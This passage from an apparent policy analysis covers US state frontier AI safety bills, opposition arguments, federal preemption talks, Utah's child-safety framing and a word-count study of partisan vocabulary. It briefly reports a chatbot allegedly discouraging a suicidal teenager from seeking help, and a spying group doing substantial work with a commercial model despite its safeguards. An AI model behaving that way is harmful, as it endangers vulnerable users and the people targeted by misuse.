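Wiener accepted the description but said that scale mattered. He told Hoover that this was not anyone's eighth-grade homework, because developers were using the algebra to build "unbelievably powerful" models. At the July hearing he added that the legislature was also considering bills on harmful uses, such as deepfakes, so the state could regulate both uses and development.

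The way governments regulate chemicals supports Wiener's argument. Every poison is "just chemistry", but governments regulate some chemicals before anyone misuses them, without banning chemistry itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a gas that killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The rule applies even to honest manufacturers, and it depends on quantity. SB 1047 similarly did not cover small models and placed duties on the makers of very large ones.

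The comparison is imperfect because 30 tonnes of phosgene is certainly dangerous, while 10^26 operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The committee's staff admitted that a model trained with a tenth as much computing might one day cause a critical harm, and that models above the threshold might be harmless.

Encryption supports the founder's argument better. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. American companies sold weaker products abroad, while foreigners could write or copy strong encryption themselves. The government largely gave up the restrictions around 2000. They failed partly because they applied to mathematical instructions that anyone with a computer could use.

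Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes enormous numbers of chips and more than $100 million, so a government can find the few companies doing it. But after a developer publishes the weights, the model is a file that people can copy across borders, much like encryption software. The founder's argument is therefore a weak objection to safety duties during training, but the founder is right that a state's power is limited after release.

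Andreessen Horowitz drew another comparison from the 1990s, saying that the decade's export limits on "supercomputers" would now cover smartphones. Computing thresholds do become outdated. But SB 1047 covered a new model only if it also cost more than $100 million to train, so models would have dropped out of the bill as computing became cheaper. The staff worried instead that a dangerous model might become cheap enough to fall outside the bill.

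### The argument after SB 1047

SB 53 dropped most of the provisions that the open-source argument had targeted. It contained no shutdown duty, release ban or new liability for harm, so it did not make developers answerable for a stranger's crime. Developers would write their own safety protocols, so one that published its weights could account for its lack of control over the model after release. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the Assembly privacy committee approved the bill 9 to 0 in July 2025.

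Daylami's main objections that month, to published protocols, audits and size thresholds, applied equally to developers who keep their weights private.

The RAISE Act had no shutdown duty either, but its June 2025 version kept a ban on deploying dangerous models, so the objection about modified copies applied to it more strongly than to SB 53. Nobody raised that objection on the Senate floor, and the 2026 amendments left open-source developers in New York with much less to object to.

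## China, foreign actors and leaving it to Congress

Opponents and doubtful legislators questioned whether a state should act at all. They pointed out, for example, that anyone can copy a published model across a border, and that the people who build or misuse one may live far from California. Some said that rivals abroad, above all China, would gain if California slowed its own companies. Others said that dangerous people would ignore the law. Business groups argued that the subject belonged to Congress because state laws would conflict. These objections do not fit together very well, because criminals who would ignore a state law would presumably ignore a federal one too.

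### China

Nobody named China in four California committee hearings: two on SB 1047 (23 April and 18 June 2024) and two on SB 53 (16 July and 11 September 2025). TikTok, which then had a Chinese owner, came up in June 2024 only because Senator Scott Wiener complained that Congress had passed no significant technology law since the 1990s apart from banning the app.

In April 2024, Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce warned that SB 1047 could "hamstring" businesses developing AI that might protect Californians from "dangerous models developed in territories beyond California's control", according to CalMatters. Those territories include other US states as well as China. His colleague Ronak Daylami worried in June about "states next door", and Ion Stoica worried in July about foreign open-source models.

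The China argument was blunter outside the hearing room. Improve the News' *Amended California AI regulation bill passes committee*, which summarizes each side's public case rather than testimony, reports critics' claim that SB 1047 would let "countries like China" dominate AI. Federal politicians also talked this way. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", and two months later the White House published an AI plan with a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. State legislators have no say over export controls or defence, which probably explains some of the difference. Lobbyists who have two minutes to address a Sacramento committee may also do better by talking about local employers.

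The China argument works only if a state law would slow American developers meaningfully, Chinese developers would avoid a similar delay, and the smaller American lead would put Californians in more danger than less careful American companies would. There is little evidence that the delay would be long. Chris Painter of METR estimated that testing would take a few weeks, and SB 53 requires less than SB 1047 did. The Chinese government has also required security assessments for many public chatbots since August 2023, although it is mostly concerned with political content.

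In January 2025, after the veto of SB 1047, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of reasoning. No state had a frontier AI law in force, so DeepSeek had narrowed the gap without state regulation slowing its American competitors. A critic of the bills can answer that each week of delay matters more when the lead is narrow. That is true, and it would be a serious objection to a law that delayed American companies by many months.

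Golombek's version of the argument was more careful than the talk of Chinese dominance because it concerned defence. A model that finds flaws in software helps people repair it as well as attack it, so SB 1047's release ban might have kept a useful tool from defenders. A developer could perhaps have met the standard by selling such a model only to vetted customers, but Golombek was right that withholding a dangerous model has a downside.

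### People who will not obey the law

In September 2025, Diane Dixon, the Republican vice chair of the Assembly privacy committee, asked Wiener whether the "nefarious element" of humanity would "even care about following the law", according to CalMatters. Wiener described the companies SB 53 covered but did not answer her question. Dixon tried again, saying that people "from someplace in the world" who were already doing bad things might fall below the bill's $500 million revenue threshold.

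This time Wiener said that developers can design large models to be harder to use for terrible purposes. He conceded that someone could always "go rogue" and build something without following the law. He said that this was true "in all aspects of life and all aspects of law", but that the bill would cover the large models that the large laboratories were known to be building.

Dixon's question applies both to a criminal who uses somebody else's model and to a developer who secretly builds a dangerous one. Wiener's remark about design is a reasonably good answer in the criminal's case. A rule that pharmacists must lock up opioids doesn't depend on thieves obeying it, and a rule for AI developers can work the same way.

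One example is the Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign that Kyla Guru of Anthropic described to legislators in August 2026. Anthropic had detected it in September 2025, the month of Dixon's question. The spies were not going to comply with Californian law, but they were using a model made by a San Francisco company that has to. This brought China into the Sacramento debate as a user of an American model, nearly the opposite of the role that critics of SB 1047 had given it.

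The same case shows the limits of Wiener's answer, because the group did a great deal of work with Anthropic's model despite the company's safeguards. SB 53 also lets each company decide how strong its safeguards should be. Wiener's answer would have suited SB 1047 better, since that bill would have required developers to reduce the risk of misuse before releasing a model.

Wiener's concession about rogue developers is larger than it seems. States keep their burglary laws even though burglars break them, but those laws deter people partly because the police can arrest burglars. A developer beyond the reach of California's courts has little reason to fear a $1 million fine. The public's main protection from such a developer is the expense of training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

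DeepSeek's R1 suggests that the expense may not be enough. Training computation is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters in use times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's published figures for the model underlying R1 are 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a thirtieth of SB 53's threshold, so the law would not have treated R1 as a frontier model even if DeepSeek had developed it in California. Dixon was worried about revenue, but a capable developer can also be "under the radar" because it trains efficiently.

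Joe Patterson, another Republican, asked about developers elsewhere, and Wiener answered that the law applied to anyone doing business in California. That covers a foreign company that sells subscriptions to Californians. It is less clear whether a company does business in the state if it only posts a model's weights online for anyone to download, and neither man raised that case.

Like Daylami, Robert Boykin of TechNet worried that SB 53 might help bad actors. In July 2025, according to CalMatters, he asked for disclosures detailed enough for oversight but not so detailed that "adversarial actors could exploit them". Wiener later decided to keep the risk assessments of unreleased models confidential, which partly addressed this concern. The bill also let companies redact trade secrets.

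Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, returned to Dixon's question just before the September vote. She agreed that nefarious actors "are not going to raise their hand and tell us who they are". Her concern was whether the state would know what risks the models posed, and she thought employees would tell it. SB 53 protects workers who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

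In July she had explained that existing law was not enough because it protected only people who reported something illegal, and much of what the bill addressed was not illegal. For example, an engineer who discovers that an unreleased model gives excellent advice on growing a pathogen may not have seen anyone break a law.

Bauer-Kahan's reply is a good one where a company hides a danger, because some of its staff will know about it. The whistleblower protection applies whatever the company's revenue, so it also reaches some of the smaller developers that worried Dixon. But it is narrower than she made it sound, because the enacted law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overhears something alarming would have to rely on older law. The protection also does nothing about a criminal working alone, or about a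 laboratory abroad, where no California court can stop an employer from firing the person who speaks up. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so its supporters cannot use this reply.

### Waiting for Congress

Golombek told senators in April 2024 that the federal government "not only should act in this space, but is already acting". He wanted states to let the federal AI Safety Institute finish its work before considering safety protocols tied to its standards. Wiener had already said in his opening statement that it would be great if Congress acted, but that it had failed to do so on social media and data privacy despite years of support from both parties. He also said an executive order was no substitute for a law because a president could revoke it "in a heartbeat".

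President Biden's order of October 2023 had required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that SB 1047 used. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute and gave it new instructions. If California had taken the Chamber's advice, it would have been waiting for that institute's standards.

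The same weakness had appeared earlier, at the June 2024 hearing, when Daylami said that people kept complaining about Congress while other parts of the federal government were acting. Bauer-Kahan asked which of those federal measures were enforceable. According to CalMatters, Daylami did not name one, and said the Chamber wanted to see what the federal work produced before deciding whether the state needed to build on it. Wiener complained that critics had promptly attacked him for modelling parts of the bill on Biden's order.

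Two Republicans shared his low opinion of Congress. Patterson thought that "something needs to happen" and did not know whether Washington would "ever" act. Scott Wilk had gone further in April, citing federal inaction as one of his reasons for voting yes and saying that "somebody's got to do it".

In June 2024, Jacqui Irwin asked whether a former colleague, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, was working on anything similar. Wiener replied that he had spoken to Obernolte and did not think there was a specific proposal. He added that a week earlier Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had said he saw nothing significant on AI moving in Congress.

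Wiener told Irwin that a uniform federal law was the ideal, and that if Congress passed a reasonable law that "occupied the field" and overrode California's, that was its decision. In August, outside the legislature, he said he probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had regulated AI safety (CalMatters, 2024). OpenAI and other critics also said they preferred a federal law. The two sides therefore disagreed about what a state should do until Congress acted, and the Chamber never said how long California should wait.

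The complaint about conflicting state laws was reasonable in 2024, when nobody knew what other states would do. So far the laws differ but don't contradict one another. For most serious incidents, New York will require a report within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days. A company can meet both deadlines by reporting everywhere within 72 hours. Illinois also requires an audit, which no other state forbids. Tracking several definitions and filing several reports is still a nuisance, but probably a small expense for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

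Boykin made a narrower and better case for federal action in July 2025. He suggested that reports of safety incidents might be "better suited for national coordination" because an incident could cross industries and borders. A flaw in a widely used model will affect people outside California, so it is odd to report it only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 as enacted partly addresses his concern by allowing the office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, if one is ever adopted.

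Opponents could have made more use of Wiener's own boasts about California's influence. He told Dixon that the state's decisions had "international reverberations", and told Patterson that it could drive the national debate. If every large developer has to obey California, its legislators are partly making policy for people in Ohio who cannot vote them out. That is a better reason to prefer Congress than the burden of paperwork, but it is a reason for California not to legislate only if Congress is willing to act.

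By July 2025 members had also seen that Congress might block state AI laws without replacing them. Two weeks before the hearing, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Wiener described the moratorium as an attempt to stop states from protecting children from sexual deepfakes, singling out the least popular effect of a much broader ban. He also said some companies had helped push it. The episode made "leave it to Congress" sound more like a request for no rules than for one good rule.

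### The Senate talks of 2026

In June 2026, almost exactly two years after Irwin's question, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft proposal, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), its three-year override would apply to state laws on AI development, which is what the frontier bills regulate.

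By September, senators were discussing something much stricter. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays terms that Reuters obtained from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and a person familiar with the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions.

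These terms are much closer to SB 1047, which included a duty of reasonable care and a release ban, than to SB 53. A federal power to block a release is also closer to the licensing that Wiener had "politely" refused than SB 1047 was, because developers would have judged their own models first under that bill. Companies that told California to leave AI safety to Congress might therefore have ended up with a stricter rule than the one they defeated.

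The effect on state laws depended largely on details that nobody had published. A broad federal override could have wiped out SB 53's whistleblower protection and the Illinois audits, which a narrow one might have left in place. The negotiators had not settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have.

Senators Cruz, John Thune (the majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) led the talks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill might appear the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far it should go. By 29 September, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said the committee could not now take up a bill until after the November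 election, and that he was "frustrated by that". According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs.

An agreement between Cruz and Klobuchar would not necessarily have satisfied other Democrats. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October the most senior Democrat on Cruz's committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

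Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could lead to a federal standard. A bill to set one would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Wiener's prediction that Congress would not act soon has held for more than two years. New York's amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, just before the new Congress meets.

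## Child safety and the Republican case for a frontier bill in Utah

White House officials pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop his AI bill, months before senators in Washington discussed overriding state AI laws. Fiefia, a former sales manager at Google, had joined the Utah House in January 2025. His bill, HB 286, covered both catastrophic risk and child safety, and he argued for it mainly by talking about one child.

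### The hearing of 27 January 2026

Fiefia opened with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Ginos (2026), in *Bill seeks greater accountability from large AI companies on child safety*, gives the fullest account of the speech, although the article misnames Raine as "Adam Reid". Fiefia said that Raine first asked the chatbot for homework help and later confided in it about depression, and that it discouraged him from turning to other people. Fiefia blamed OpenAI for rushing out a new version to keep up with a competitor, and said "a teenager paid the price".

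His best-known witness was the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who was in Utah for the Sundance Film Festival and was preparing a film about AI. He spoke for about four minutes, the Deseret News (2026) reported, and said that AI could help or harm and that "our kids" suffered the harm most. He also said that more laws governed making and selling a sandwich than governed AI. That was an exaggeration, since ordinary injury law also applies to chatbots, and Raine's parents were already suing OpenAI under it.

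Utah publishes a recording of the hearing but no transcript, so the best guide to what the committee heard is the witness list in the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026). Seven members of the public spoke for the bill, including the heads of Utah Parents United and Smartphone Free Childhood US. Judging by their organisations' names, six of the seven worked on parenting, schooling or children's use of technology. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53 in California, helped Fiefia present the bill and was the witness most likely to discuss catastrophic risk. Four local news reports quote Gordon-Levitt but not Wisor, so they may understate how much the committee heard about that risk.

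Fiefia's reported remarks on mass harm were brief and general. He said that when powerful systems fail or someone misuses them, "the damage doesn't stay small". The reports don't quote him on biological weapons or the power grid, Scott Wiener's examples in California.

The speeches made HB 286 sound like mainly a child safety bill, but its text contained more requirements on catastrophic risk. A company's public safety plan against catastrophic risk had to describe ten things, and its child protection plan seven. Companies would also have had to report to the state every three months on catastrophic risks from models they used internally, with no equivalent requirement for risks to children.

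The publicity also mixed the two subjects. The Utah Policy press release *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* reported that 90 percent of Utah voters supported requiring developers to adopt safety protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children". Because the question combined the two aims, the result doesn't show how many voters would have supported protocols for critical risks alone.

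### What the bill left out, and who objected

Fiefia presented the bill as limited government. He told the committee that it contained "no content mandates, no government pre-approval, no micromanaging algorithms", according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (2026). He said he had already removed provisions that required an outside audit and created standards for safety protocols. He argued that companies had promised to work on safety, and the state was asking them to post their plans publicly.

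He also said that the bill "doesn't touch development", which was not quite true, because it would have required companies to secure the weights of unreleased models and manage the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. Those duties are modest, but they start before a product reaches the public. The claim mattered because Utah's Republican leaders opposed regulating development (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*).

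Two witnesses opposed the bill. May Kennedy of the Abundance Institute, a Utah nonprofit that promotes new technology, said that its definitions were too vague. According to KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt visits Utah to urge regulations on 'amoral' AI companies*, she gave the example of "severe emotional distress" to a minor. She said that children are not good at regulating their emotions and that the bill left AI companies to interpret the phrase. The bill did not define the phrase, but courts have long used it in injury cases. The bill also required that the chatbot's behaviour would count as intentional or reckless in a human, so a child crying over a homework answer would not have been enough.

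Andrew Wood of TechNet, a technology trade association, told the committee that HB 286 went well beyond the California and New York laws and would make Utah "an outlier nationally". The bill did go further by requiring a child protection plan, which neither of those laws does. Utah News Dispatch reports that Wood also objected to faster timelines. The substitute text set an ordinary deadline of 15 days for reporting an incident, the same as California's and much longer than New York's. But the committee adopted that text after Wood spoke, so he may have been discussing the earlier version.

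Wood's better objection was that the bill "improperly conflates" child safety with highly technical requirements for frontier models.

Some Republicans on the committee had reservations too. Paul Cutler wanted clearer definitions, and Leah Hansen said that families were also responsible for keeping their children safe. Hansen's point applies only to the half of the bill that deals with chatbots and child safety, because parents can't stop a stranger from using a model to attack a power station.

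Doug Owens, a Democrat, moved to recommend the bill, and the committee agreed by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent. Cutler and Hansen both voted yes, as did Fiefia, who sat on the committee.

### One death and rules about mass harm

Fiefia told Raine's story again on the House floor on 5 February. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* quotes him as saying that the company released the chatbot two weeks early to beat a competitor and "didn't follow their own safety protocols". Everything the station quotes from the speech is about Raine.

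He argued that competition pushes companies to release products too soon, and that they break their own safety rules to do it. Since those rules protect nobody if companies can break them without penalty, he said, the state should make companies publish their plans and fine those that don't follow them.

Fiefia's argument depends mostly on the claim about broken rules, because releasing a product early is not careless if the company has finished its tests. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI cut its safety testing short to launch ahead of Google. Fiefia treated this allegation as an established fact, although no court had decided the matter when he spoke and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death.

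If the allegation is true, the child safety half of HB 286 was well suited to address the conduct. Before putting a new model into a widely used chatbot that minors were likely to use, a large developer would have had to publish a summary of its child safety assessments and their results. A company that had skipped its tests would have had to delay the launch, admit the gap or lie, and the bill banned materially false statements. But Fiefia had dropped the idea of setting standards for the protocols, so a company could have written undemanding ones and followed them, as under SB 53.

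Raine's story gives much less support to the half of the bill about catastrophic risk, because that half concerned single incidents of mass harm and Raine was one user having private conversations over several months. Tests for the two dangers have little in common, since a model that responds well to a suicidal teenager might still explain how to grow a pathogen.

The thresholds in HB 286 were designed for catastrophic risk and did not suit child safety either. The bill's child protection duties applied only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) defended the bill by citing Raine and Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI. Character.AI was far smaller than OpenAI and almost certainly fell below the revenue threshold, so the bill would have done nothing about another case like Setzer's.

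A defender could answer that Raine's story is evidence about how companies behave. Whether a model endangers one user or a city, the same executives decide when to release it, under the same pressure from rivals. If they rushed a release despite a risk as easy to foresee as harm to a depressed teenager, they might do the same when the risk is harder to test for.

This is a reasonable argument for making safety promises binding. It does not show that a catastrophe is likely, and it relies on a disputed case at one company. Companies may also be more careful about weapons than about distressed users, because the safety frameworks they had published by then focused on weapons and cyberattacks.

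Wiener had kept child safety and catastrophic risk further apart. In September 2025, about two weeks after Raine's parents sued, he called a child's suicide encouraged by a chatbot "catastrophic for that family" but conceded that SB 53 might not cover it, according to CalMatters. A single death is well below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. SB 53 also requires companies to report a loss of control over a model that causes a death, but a developer would probably argue that a chatbot giving terrible advice is not out of control. Fiefia closed this gap by adding a separate definition of a "child safety incident" that harm to one minor could meet.

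### The White House letter

After Fiefia's floor speech, Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means postponing it while leaving it on the calendar. Utah Public Radio reports no speech against it. The Utah Legislature's list of actions shows that the bill went back to the House Rules Committee on 3 March and died on 6 March, the last day of the session. It never left the House, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the Senate.

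The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated 12 February, says the administration is "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It gives no reasons and suggests no amendments.

Snider made his motion a week before the memo, not a few days after it as Utah Public Radio reports, so the memo cannot have caused the motion. Pressure from the White House still might have caused it. Axios' *Scoop*, which revealed the memo, cites a source who said that officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia not to move the bill, and those conversations could have begun before the floor debate. The memo had a clearer effect afterwards, when House leaders left the bill where it was.

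KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) notes that President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. But the exception did not cover HB 286's rules on catastrophic risk, and combining them with child safety gave opponents a reason to reject the whole bill.

House Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters he understood the administration's concerns about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". But HB 286 regulated private developers rather than the federal government, excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and let companies redact published documents to protect national security. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, also said the White House had raised national security, but he did not explain the concern when a reporter asked. Schultz had earlier signed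 a letter, quoted by FOX 13, opposing a federal moratorium on state AI laws because it would "undermine state sovereignty".

Schultz was willing to proceed with a separate bill about children. Fiefia's HB 438 would have required companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human. Its Senate sponsor was Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader to whom the White House had sent its memo about HB 286. The House passed HB 438 by 68 votes to 1, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. The contrast suggests that House leaders disliked HB 286 because of its frontier provisions. But the Senate rejected HB 438 by 15 votes to 12 on 5 March, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026).

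Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, divided the subject in a similar way at a Politico event in February. He said it was "one thing" for a company to develop its model in competition with China, but that he would get involved "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". This strongly defended Utah's right to protect children but did little to support the other half of Fiefia's bill. *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026) reported that by September Cox wanted whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, both of which had been in HB 286. He was now asking Congress for a national framework.

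Outside the chamber, other Republicans defended the whole bill. On 3 March, the day it went back to the Rules Committee, more than 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that state-led AI laws were "fully consistent with conservative principles" (quoted in *GOP state lawmakers urge White House to halt efforts*, 2026). In *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation*, Haskins warned conservatives against confusing "limited government" with "no rules for the biggest players". Neither argument depends on child safety, and either could have supported the catastrophic risk provisions on the House floor.

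Despite having opposed the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary in June by 69.5 percent to 30.5, and he is now senator-elect. Voters weigh many things in a primary, so the result does not show what they thought of HB 286. If Fiefia tries again in 2027, federal law may treat the two halves of his bill differently. Broadband Breakfast reports that a bill in Congress from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audits and incident reporting on developers, but would preserve state rules protecting minors. An outline that Trahan published in November would preserve state laws that are more protective.

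### Michigan's HB 4668

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Michigan Republican, had already proposed a stricter frontier bill without building it around child safety. She introduced it on 24 June 2025 (Michigan Legislature, *House Bill No. 4668*, 2025). It would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. These developers would have to follow safety protocols and hire outside auditors. Gander Newsroom reports that the bill defines a "critical risk" as one that could kill or seriously harm more than 100 people or do more than $100 million in damage. The damage threshold in Utah's bill is $1 billion, ten times as high.

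The reported committee testimony began with catastrophic risk. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which helped present HB 286 in Utah, said that AI "increasingly behaves in ways that its creators struggle to control", according to MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*. Doris said many experts expected "a much scarier place" within a year. Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment also testified about the need for the bill and for HB 4667, Lightner's companion bill, which would create new crimes involving AI.

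Timing may partly explain the difference from Utah. Lightner introduced her bill two months before Raine's parents sued OpenAI, so the lawsuit could not have inspired it. In July, Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) described the bill as a measure against cyberattacks and other threats to public safety, and reported that it had support from both parties.

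Opponents in Michigan also made arguments that weren't about children. The Mackinac Center (2025), a free-market think tank, predicted in an essay that Lightner's two bills would drive AI development out of the state, "likely to China or other Asian economies". The House Judiciary Committee reported HB 4668 without amendment in September 2025, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025). The House then sent the bill to another committee, and it has not become law.

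## Whether the vocabulary split along party lines

Republicans sponsored the frontier bills in Utah and Michigan, and Democrats sponsored those in California, New York and Illinois. Doug Fiefia and Scott Wiener both argued that companies should have to keep the safety promises they had already made, so at least one of the main arguments was shared across parties. Their colleagues' words might still have differed by party. A word is party-coded if members of one party use it so much more than members of the other that it helps a listener guess the speaker's party.

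In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (2019), the economists Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy looked for words that distinguished the parties in speeches to Congress from 1873 onwards. For more than a century, a speaker's words revealed little about their party. That changed sharply in the early 1990s, around the time Republicans began to call the estate tax a "death tax". There appears to be no published study of this kind on AI debates in state legislatures.

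The California Assembly gave a clear example of party-coded language on 28 August 2024, the day it passed SB 1047. Later that afternoon, according to CalMatters, members debated whether undocumented immigrants could apply for state help to buy a home. Among the first seven members to speak, the Republicans Bill Essayli and Kate Sanchez said "illegal immigrants" four times between them, and none of the three Democrats used the phrase. "Undocumented" was a weaker sign of party because Essayli and another Republican, Tom Lackey, used it too. If the AI debates split in the same way, they should contain a phrase that only one party's members used.

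### Two ways to count

The simplest fair measure is how many times a party's members said a word per thousand words they spoke. This corrects for one side talking far more than the other, as the sponsor's side usually does at a hearing.

Rates are unreliable when the numbers are small. If Republicans speak only 300 words, one extra remark changes their rate by more than three per thousand. The smoothed log-odds ratio deals with this problem. Suppose Republicans used a word *r* times out of *R* words, and Democrats used it *d* times out of *D*. The measure is

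ln[(*r* + ½) / (*R* − *r* + ½)] − ln[(*d* + ½) / (*D* − *d* + ½)]

Each bracket compares the number of times a party used the word with the number of other words it spoke. The result is zero if both parties used the word at the same rate, positive if Republicans used it more, and negative if Democrats did. The smoothing adds a half to each count so that a word one party never used doesn't get an infinite score.

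The next step is to divide the score by its standard error, which is roughly √[1/(*r* + ½) + 1/(*d* + ½)]. A result above about 2 or below about −2 would be unusual if the parties used the word equally often.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn refined this method in *Fightin' Words* (2008) by making the amount added to each count depend on how common the word is in general. When they tried it on US Senate speeches about abortion, it picked out words such as "women" for Democrats and "babies" for Republicans, while cruder methods had picked out very common or very rare words.

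Counting by party also requires identifying the legislators, and CalMatters' speaker labels are unreliable for this. CalMatters apparently applies the label "Legislator" only to people who are still in office. Devon Mathis and Scott Wilk, two Republicans who spoke in favour of SB 1047, have since left the legislature and are labelled "Person". A count limited to speakers labelled "Legislator" would omit them both and make the debate look more partisan than it was.

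### "Innovation" on 11 September 2025

Legislators from both parties used the word "innovation," which the business groups that opposed the bills relied on heavily. In CalMatters' transcript of the Assembly privacy committee's September 2025 hearing on SB 53, Wiener, a Democrat, said it six times and the Republican vice chair, Diane Dixon, said it twice.

| Speaker | Words spoken | Uses of "innovation" | Uses per thousand words |
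|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener, Democrat | 1,480 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, Democrat | 650 | 0 | 0 |
| Diane Dixon, Republican | 245 | 2 | 8.2 |
| Joe Patterson, Republican | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Both Democrats | 2,130 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Both Republicans | 302 | 2 | 6.6 |

The result reverses when adjusted for how much each person spoke. Dixon used the word at twice Wiener's rate, and the two Republicans together used it at more than twice the Democrats' rate.

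Wiener did not say "innovation" in his opening speech of about 470 words. Dixon then asked how the committee could know that the bill would not stifle innovation, and Wiener said the word five times in his 240-word answer and once more in reply to another of her questions. It is hard to deny that a bill would stifle innovation without using the word, so his six uses mostly reflect how fully he answered Dixon. A less talkative sponsor would have used the word a different number of times in the same disagreement.

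Dixon feared that the bill would damage innovation, while Wiener said it would protect innovation from the backlash after a disaster. A useful count of the word "innovation" would therefore record what each speaker claimed about it and who had brought it up. Even that would be complicated, because Adam Billen and Teri Olle, who testified for the bill, had already said the word four times before Dixon spoke.

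Eight uses of "innovation" are too few to establish a difference between the parties. Republicans' odds of saying the word were about 2.7 times the Democrats' odds, a log-odds ratio of 1.0. With a standard error of 0.74, the smoothed score is about 1.3, well short of 2, and the true odds ratio could plausibly lie between 0.6 and 12. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats each use as a separate event although five of them came in a single answer.

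The next table shows how many times legislators said the singular word "innovation" in four California committee hearings. It excludes witnesses because they have no party role in the hearings.

| Hearing | Bill | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2024 | SB 1047 | 10 | 1 |
| 18 June 2024 | SB 1047 | 8 | 0 |
| 16 July 2025 | SB 53 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 September 2025 | SB 53 | 6 | 2 |
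| All four | | 34 | 3 |

Based on a rough count of words spoken, Democrats said "innovation" about three times per thousand words and Republicans less than twice. The September result has reversed again, but this difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

Most of the apparent difference between the parties comes from one sponsor, Wiener, defending his bill. He accounts for 29 of the Democrats' 34 uses, and without him each party's rate is between one and two per thousand. On 23 April 2024, according to CalMatters, he said the word nine times in his opening speech, partly because he was boasting about San Francisco and partly because he expected the objection.

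Republican legislators hardly ever used the word "innovation", but the lobbyists who testified against the bills did. Anyone who remembers the hearings as Democrats arguing for safety and Republicans arguing for innovation may be thinking of the lobbyists.

### The Assembly debates SB 1047

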